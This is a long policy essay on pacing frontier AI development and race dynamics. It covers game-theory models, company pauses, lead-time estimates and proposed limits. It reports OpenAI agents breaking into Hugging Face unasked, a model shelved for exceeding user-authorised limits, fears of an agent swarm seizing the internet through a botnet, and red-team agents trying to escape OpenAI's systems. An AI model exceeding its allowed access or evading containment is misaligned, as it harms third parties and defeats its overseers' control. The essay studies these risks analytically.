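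Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit what readers can judge. These assessors can see far more than ordinary users of a released model could, but they are far fewer than the 10,000 researchers Kokotajlo has in mind.

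### Do early accidents prevent later ones?

After a run of security incidents in the summer of 2026, some critics of delay argued that disasters are inevitable, because AI models will keep improving and researchers are unlikely to work out soon how to make them reliably do what people intend. Earlier disasters would tend to be milder because they would involve weaker models, and one or two public ones might alert people to the danger. On this view, better containment and delayed releases reduce harm now but make the first disaster worse when it comes.

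In a version from August 2026, the writer called it immoral to argue for weaker safeguards or rushed releases, because even an early disaster could cause enormous suffering. The writer recommended talking less about containment and delay and more about transparency inside AI companies and the misalignment of their models. Yet the same writer would rather a company release a dangerous, misaligned model to the public than keep it under tight control and use it for research. It is hard to act on that preference without releasing a model one believes is dangerous.

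The conclusion also needs more than the premise that disasters are inevitable. An early accident is useful only if it makes later ones rarer or less harmful. Suppose an early accident does 1 unit of harm and later disasters are expected to do 100. If the early accident reduces that later harm by a fraction *w*, the total is:

1 + 100 × (1 − *w*)

If *w* is zero, the early accident only adds to the harm, and the total is 101. If *w* is above 1%, the early accident reduces total harm in this example, which explains why the argument appeals to people who expect a far larger disaster later. If the early accident does 20 units of harm, it reduces the total only if *w* exceeds 20%. Early accidents could also increase later harm, for instance by making people used to them. If later harm rose by 5%, the total in the original example would be 106.

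A warning shot is a visible accident, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to expect a small *w*. People may take notice of an AI's first clumsy escape attempt but dismiss a later, more competent one as old news. The clearest disasters may also come from systems too clumsy to pose the greatest danger, so people could blame the wrong kind of AI.

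Recent events offer a limited test of whether companies learn from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. What OpenAI learned from that was evidently not enough to prevent the September breach that led it to pause training. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

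Society can also get evidence of misaligned behaviour without a public disaster, if developers monitor their models closely and publish what they catch before it does serious damage. Looking less carefully and waiting for an attack to succeed seems unlikely to produce better evidence. Companies may keep their findings to themselves, but that is a reason to require disclosure rather than to release dangerous models sooner.

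### Gradual release at OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI still defends broad access as a form of safety. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies developed seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests around it. They also call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

OpenAI has kept releasing models while holding some back. On 29 September 2026 it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertises as having nearly the intelligence of its flagship, Astra, at a fifth of the price. At about the same time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after OpenAI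 scrapped its predecessor. During this delay, the public still had models only slightly weaker than the one OpenAI withheld.

OpenAI has also moved some checks to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects releases to slow because it demands stronger evidence during training. It also reports that the company can now stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. Employees may give internal models access to the company's code and messages, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring during internal use.

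These changes partly follow the advice in *Beware delaying public deployment*, since they put checks on the systems that might build their successors. But OpenAI has not adopted the paper's suggestion that companies release such systems publicly before using them for research. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If those systems improve faster than the company can safely release them, the gap between its internal and public systems could widen even with careful checks.

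On 1 December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed a limit (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published how its models' scores have changed over time. This gives outsiders another way to follow the company's progress without access to its latest models, but they cannot verify the scores because the calculation uses OpenAI's internal code.

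## The case for restraint even when others may not follow

If nobody yet knows how to control a sufficiently powerful AI system, a careful company that builds one first can't control it any better than a careless one could. In that case, the careful company loses nothing by giving up its lead. Katja Grace rests much of her case for slowing AI development on this possibility.

### When winning harms the winner

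Grace starts with an ordinary arms race between two players, who can each build or pass. A player who builds loses 1 unit but, if the other passes, takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. She then changes the game so that if anyone builds, both players lose everything they own. In a third version, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise works as in the arms race. Her rules give the payoffs below, with A's first in each pair.

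| A's choice | B's choice | The winner benefits | An uncontrolled system harms both | 50% chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Build | Pass | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Pass | Build | −10, 9 | −10, −11 | −10, −1 |
| Build | Build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, A should build regardless of what B does. If B passes, A gets 9 by building instead of 0, and if B builds, A loses 1 by building instead of 10. The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. When building destroys everything, A should pass regardless of what B does. If B passes, building would cause the destruction, and if B builds, everything is lost anyway and building only adds its own cost, so A has no reason to race even against a reckless rival.

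In the mixed game, A should copy B. If B passes, A gets 0 by passing and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by passing and −6 by building. Both players will therefore pass if they trust each other and build if they don't.

With these payoffs, A should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, copy B if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is higher. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, which would put real developers in an arms race, well below the 45% threshold. But the payoffs make extinction no worse for a player than losing everything to a rival, and Grace stresses that she made up the payoff numbers.

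Suppose instead that destruction has a 10% chance of happening and each player loses 200 units if it does. If B passes, A should pass too, since building alone gives it an expected −12. But if B builds, A can expect −29 by passing and −21 by building. However terrible the catastrophe, passing doesn't remove the risk B has created, and it lets B win. A does better by passing alone only if its own building would add enough danger. If a second builder raises the risk from 10% to 15%, for example, building gives A an expected −31, so A should pass even though B builds.

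In an article for Time, Grace lists this added danger among the factors that change the strategic situation, along with how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

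Decision-makers may also have different payoffs from everybody else. Grace points out that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers chasing money or fame may care a great deal. A company can therefore be in the arms race of the first game while the public would prefer that nobody built.

Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and one player's safety work partly protects the other. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival does no safety work itself but benefits from half of the careful player's. The careful player does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though its chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good and uses them only to show how easily the answer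 changes. This example depends heavily on the rival using the careful player's safety work, which a secret developer might not do.

### Followers and borrowed time

If a careful developer in the lead pauses, a rival that progresses partly by copying it, for example by distilling its models or reading its research, may have to slow down too. The displacement calculation assumed that the rival would keep going at full speed. If leading speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits, the field should slow down somewhat when the leader does.

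This only partly protects the leader's position. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's work to learn from, so it may slow down only as it catches up. The leader could therefore lose its lead during a pause even if the frontier hardly moved. Mowshowitz touches on the distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier when he writes that America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the worry is that Chinese developers would then push the frontier far forward themselves. A secret developer that does its own research and copies nothing would not slow down.

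Rivals might also hold back for reasons of their own. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Very different countries barely pursue either, apparently without any explicit agreement, and Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Countries evidently don't build everything that would make them more competitive. But few governments believed that human cloning would decide which country dominates the world, so these examples are weaker evidence of how governments will treat AI.

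Even a temporary delay could help. Grace notes that one extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and that the delay would matter even if only a tiny part of that time went towards making AI safer. Relations between countries and public opinion can also change in a year. She says public opinion shifted quickly in February 2020 as new evidence arrived.

The benefit of a delay to safety research depends on its timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that one or two extra years of research on making AI do what its developers intend could greatly reduce the risk. Grace concedes that a developer able to delay only for a limited time might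 do better to do so later, when its systems are closer to the dangerous ones.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a careful developer that uses its whole lead for safety may still make AI somewhat safer, but only an agreement with its rivals can provide enough time.

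### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies sent the US government a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories asked the government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

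Reece (2026) quotes the letter's central idea, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, so there is no commitment yet to comply with. Somebody would first have to work out how to verify a slowdown. IFP, an American policy think tank that takes the letter as its starting point, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification.

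Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the first game in Grace's table. If so, each company would gain by breaking an agreement whenever it could do so undetected, and the agreement would need inspections and penalties. If the companies are in the mixed game instead, each would willingly slow down once it was confident the others were slowing down too. Inspections would still help, mainly by giving companies that confidence.

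### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a plan for pacing the AI industry that would start with inspectors. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Under his plan, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

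Under the first step, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

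In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Competitors who agree to go slower may break competition law, so he wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The article describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

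Amodei considers the evaluators essential for verifying any agreement on pace, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot fine the company. Companies may also show evaluators less than they promised, as Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI did.

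Amodei has since moved towards Karpf's position. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI research from becoming fully automated. It would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

A law of this kind could give inspectors power inside American companies, but checking a limit between countries would be harder. Amodei's model is SALT, the 1970s agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

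### Pachocki's limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a limit that depends on what a model can do rather than on how fast a company is moving. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he bases the limit partly on perplexity, the measure Altman and Brockman adopted in their December proposal. A language model reads text in short chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower log-perplexity means better prediction.

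GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%. A recent model with a score of about 0.76, or 47%, started to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones.

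He therefore asks developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before any of them crosses it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would also need shared methods for testing models beyond the limit by the time anyone first used those models. The agreement would restrain training and internal use, whereas checks at release come after both.

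Most of the agreement has yet to be written. Pachocki has not specified the condition, how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He also has not set a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different data, but thinks they could find a way to compare their models if they were more open.

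He also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pre-training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress between them, so the "other measurements" Pachocki suggests adding are essential. A METR employee, speaking personally, still considers perplexity much better than a limit on computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

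Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, but he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause (ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*).

### The builder who never signed

Any public agreement binds only the developers who honestly report what they are doing. It may also make cheating more attractive. In Grace's model of an arms race, a player gains most by building while the other passes, so a secret developer stands to gain more when the honest ones keep their word.

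Amodei's answer for known companies is to have evaluators work inside them. The evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company trains and uses its models as it claims to, he says in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company would find it much harder to hide a large training run from people who work alongside its staff than from the public. Evaluators can't check a state programme or an unknown group that doesn't let them in.

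Amodei wants to make it harder for developers in China to catch up while others slow down. He supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These policies would also slow a secret developer that needed foreign chips or copied models. They would have less effect on one that already had enough chips and ideas of its own, and it is uncertain whether anybody would detect such a project.

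The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues that developers should slow down first and use the time to build checks on covert development, whereas critics often want reliable verification before anyone slows down. Until those checks existed, honest developers would be relying on their lead. The risk would be modest if they were far ahead and slowed down only briefly, but it would grow the longer the slowdown lasted and the closer a hidden rival might be.

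Pachocki's proposal has no comparable answer, since only developers who joined the agreement would report their scores. He accepts that publishing OpenAI's own scores helps competitors, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

An agreement might also restrain only the release of models. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Companies that did this would widen the gap between their internal and public models without giving safety researchers more time before the next system.

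### Would China pause?

The US government says it opposes a slowdown because America must not lose to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump said during a visit to Ireland. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. By this reasoning, America cannot pause if China would keep going regardless.

This is the first game in Grace's table, with the largest possible prize. It assumes that the winner could control what it built. If it couldn't, a Chinese victory would be a disaster for China too, and Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to slow down. Grace also observes that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because America would accept.

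Chinese suspicion is nevertheless an obstacle. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Anthropic has argued that democracies "must lead in AI development" and should avoid helping China catch up. The chip controls that would make it safer for America to slow down also give China a reason to suspect that the slowdown is a trick.

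The New Indian Express describes a theoretical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. Cutting the follower's chip supply doesn't end this pattern, but the follower stops sprinting once it believes that a catastrophe would do it more harm. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might achieve more than further export controls. The controls could still give America more time to persuade China, which is how Amodei would use them.

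The two governments have agreed on narrower matters. In November 2024 they declared that AI should not make decisions about using nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement required anyone to stop building any AI system. America has some room to exercise restraint first, because it has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity to China's 15%, according to The Korea Times.

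Lifland would use that room to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz reads this as an objection to a pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would apply even to a pause that everybody joined.

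## Whether rivals overtake a developer that holds back

Bessent says America cannot pause because China won't, and Anthropic says a unilateral pause would let the most careless developers set the pace. Both claims depend on how far behind the rivals are, which researchers can measure for released models.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken first place, and they typically kept it for about seven weeks.

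These figures exaggerate how often one company overtakes another, because companies often beat their own records. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro in first place, and GPT-5 Pro then replaced GPT-5. Google seems to have been the only other company to lead on Epoch's scores between August 2025 and June 2026, when its Gemini 3 Pro was ahead for 23 days until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.3, only 0.3 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out seven weeks later, and the uncertainty in each score is several points.

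Developers of open-weight models are further behind. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date when that day's best open-weight model could have matched the frontier, allowing for error in the scores. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the frontier's, the average lag grew to six months.

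The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also can't score models that outsiders are unable to test. Anthropic used Claude Mythos for months before the public could, so a rival that matched Anthropic's public models during those months would still have been behind its internal one.

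The gap also varies by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cyberattacks in summer 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. But AISI warns that open-weight developers may not be able to copy the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities at 6 to 7 months.

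Chinese developers, many of whom publish their models' weights, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months (Epoch AI).

Subtracting the length of a pause from the leader's lead time gives a first estimate of the lead that remains. This assumes that the leader stops completely and its rivals continue at the same speed.

| Rival's starting position | After a two-week pause | After a three-month pause | After a one-year pause |
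|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks behind, like Anthropic in spring 2026 | Leader 5 weeks ahead | Leader 6 weeks behind | Leader about 10 months behind |
| 4 months behind, like open-weight developers | Leader 3.5 months ahead | Leader 1 month ahead | Leader 8 months behind |
| 7 months behind, like Chinese developers | Leader 6.5 months ahead | Leader 4 months ahead | Leader 5 months behind |

A leading developer that paused for two weeks would probably keep its lead, unless a rival was already about to overtake it. If it paused for three months, it would lose its lead to another large American company. Whether that made the world less safe would depend on whether the new leader was less careful. It is hard to argue that either OpenAI or Anthropic is less careful than the other, since employees of both have signed the same letter on pacing. If the leader alone paused for a year, Chinese and open-weight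 developers could overtake it, though they would still be behind any American company that had kept going.

A pause sets the leader back further if AI is already speeding up its research. Suppose the leader is progressing twice as fast as its rival. Measured at the rival's pace, three months of work would add three months to its lead, while a three-month pause would reduce the lead by three months. Pausing would therefore leave its lead six months shorter than if it had kept working.

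### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back at times in the second half of 2026, which partly tests these estimates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models in research whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

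Anthropic did not join the pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even so, OpenAI evidently remained competitive after pausing part of its training for two weeks. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the following week it revealed that an even stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

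Some of the new safeguards continued to use resources after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that permanently devotes that much computing power to monitoring may fall further behind over a year than it would by stopping for two weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company still released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and continued its security research. It had teams of agents try to escape from its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in the widely used compression tool Brotli (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*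 (2026)).

OpenAI says this pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has a reason to make it, because it wants common standards that would stop faster competitors from gaining an advantage over companies that test their systems for longer. Z.ai was one of the rivals that kept going, and by mid-October, about two weeks after the pause ended, its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyberattacks. It was still 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

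Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra limited only what OpenAI released. The company kept selling the original GPT-6 Astra for the nearly two months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.2 on the market by 9 November, and some customers may have preferred it to GPT-6 Astra, which dated from early September. Losing them would not have stopped OpenAI from developing GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November, applies to an earlier stage, the pre-training of its next flagship model. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei says will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will extend the delay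 if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

This delay is the harder test because six weeks is nearly as long as the seven-week gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the spring. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month. But the result isn't known yet, because any effect on the race would appear only when the companies release the models they are training now.

Even the completed pauses cannot show how restraint affects a developer's lead. A model released in September depends mostly on work from earlier months, so the release of Astra is weak evidence of how much the August pause set OpenAI back. Without the pause, OpenAI might have released a better model, or the same one sooner. Rivals learned of the pause when OpenAI announced it on August 18, and could hardly have changed their plans before training resumed. Companies may also pause when they expect it to do little harm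 to their position, in which case even a policy that generally hurts developers would appear harmless.

The pauses count against a cruder version of the displacement argument, in which any pause, however short, puts a company out of the race. They provide almost no evidence about the effects of a pause of six months or a year.

They also complicate Karnofsky's prediction that a lone pause would help rivals recruit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, among others. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing recklessly. A pause may give staff like these a reason to stay. Others may leave to work at the frontier, and nobody has published a count of either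 group.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

If companies publish their progress, rivals can see how close the race is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined the consequences in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

In the model, each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

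A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team is equally happy whoever builds a safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both can see that one is ahead by an amount *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will overtake if

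*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a larger lead allows more caution. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1, it can be perfectly safe and still stay in front.

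Now suppose that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same safety level, *μ*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller. Working through the model for two teams gives these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that luck might give them:

| Highest possible capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
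|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when the teams don't know how close the race is, because each then chooses a moderate level of safety. When both teams can see that they are nearly level, either can win by cutting safety slightly, so they undercut each other until little safety remains. They can be more careful when one team is far ahead, but in this model close races are more common than lopsided ones.

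In the second row, learning a rival's capability raises the danger from 33% to 42%, which is the result that worries people about openness. In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, full information is safer than each team knowing only about itself.

More competitors increase the risk of disaster. With *n* teams that know nothing, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*). Under the conditions in the second row, two such teams would be perfectly safe, but five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

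The model is a good reason to doubt that more visibility is always safer. Public rankings show that OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart, and the model predicts the least caution when developers are that close. But that prediction depends on several assumptions, most of which advocates of openness reject.

The model assumes that teams adjust their safety to what they learn about each other. If rivals race as hard as they can whatever they learn, as Kokotajlo now believes, publishing a company's progress cannot make them more reckless. The model also leaves out any government or public that might see a dangerous project and stop it, so information can only help the teams compete. Finally, it assumes that the teams cannot make an agreement and check that everyone is keeping it.

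The teams in the model learn about each other's capability but not each other's precautions. Outside evaluators could report on both. If the leader and the follower could each confirm that the other was being careful, they might be able to slow down together, which the model doesn't allow. The model also assumes that each team's safety work protects only its own system.

This suggests that companies should be more careful about some disclosures than others. Outsiders can act on published evidence of a dangerous flaw, and rivals learn little from it about how close the race is. But a published score that shows a competitor to be two weeks behind might encourage both companies to cut corners. OpenAI's perplexity scores give outsiders a little to act on, but might also encourage some corner-cutting.

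No column in the table covers secret development, where a hidden team can follow the leader's published progress but the leader doesn't know the team exists. The hidden team could work out how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader could not respond. A leader that merely suspects a hidden rival may cut its own safety for no reason. Openness by known companies would not remove this imbalance and might help the hidden team judge its chances.

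### How much followers depend on the leader

The subtraction in the first table treats all developers as independent, but many followers progress partly by using the leaders' work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could still compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

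Such a company could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first is a direct way to overtake the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies will invent better methods faster than large ones, which can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Much of the research that produced modern language models came from Google and OpenAI.

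Rivals can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasons at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, in some cases using several times less computing power to train them. Merely learning that something is possible can persuade others to attempt it. But a company that knew a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

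Training on a leader's outputs probably helps more. About 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that such copying can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Smaller copies are also less capable. R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, a copy with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

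Press reports can make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of an Anthropic release in February 2026, and Fast Company Middle East called GLM-5 "Opus-like", comparing it to Anthropic's Claude Opus. But GLM-5 scored 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6. That gap was larger than the average gap between open-weight and closed models that spring.

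If a follower depends on copying, a long pause helps it less than the first table suggests. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader stops for a year. It still catches up in seven months, but then it has nothing left to copy and continues at half speed, so it ends the year two and a half months ahead instead of five. If it cannot advance the frontier at all, it ends the year level with the leader. These speeds are invented, and a follower that has caught up can more easily move ahead with a single good idea, so it is uncertain how much the follower's dependence on copying protects the leader.

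Whether rivals catch up also depends on the kind of restraint. A leader that delays releasing its newest model slows rivals down even if it continues its research, because they can't train on that model's outputs. If the leader pauses training but still sells its best model, rivals can keep learning from it. A leader that stops using AI in its own research gives up an advantage. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow in the next few years, because companies with more computers can run more copies of the best models as researchers.

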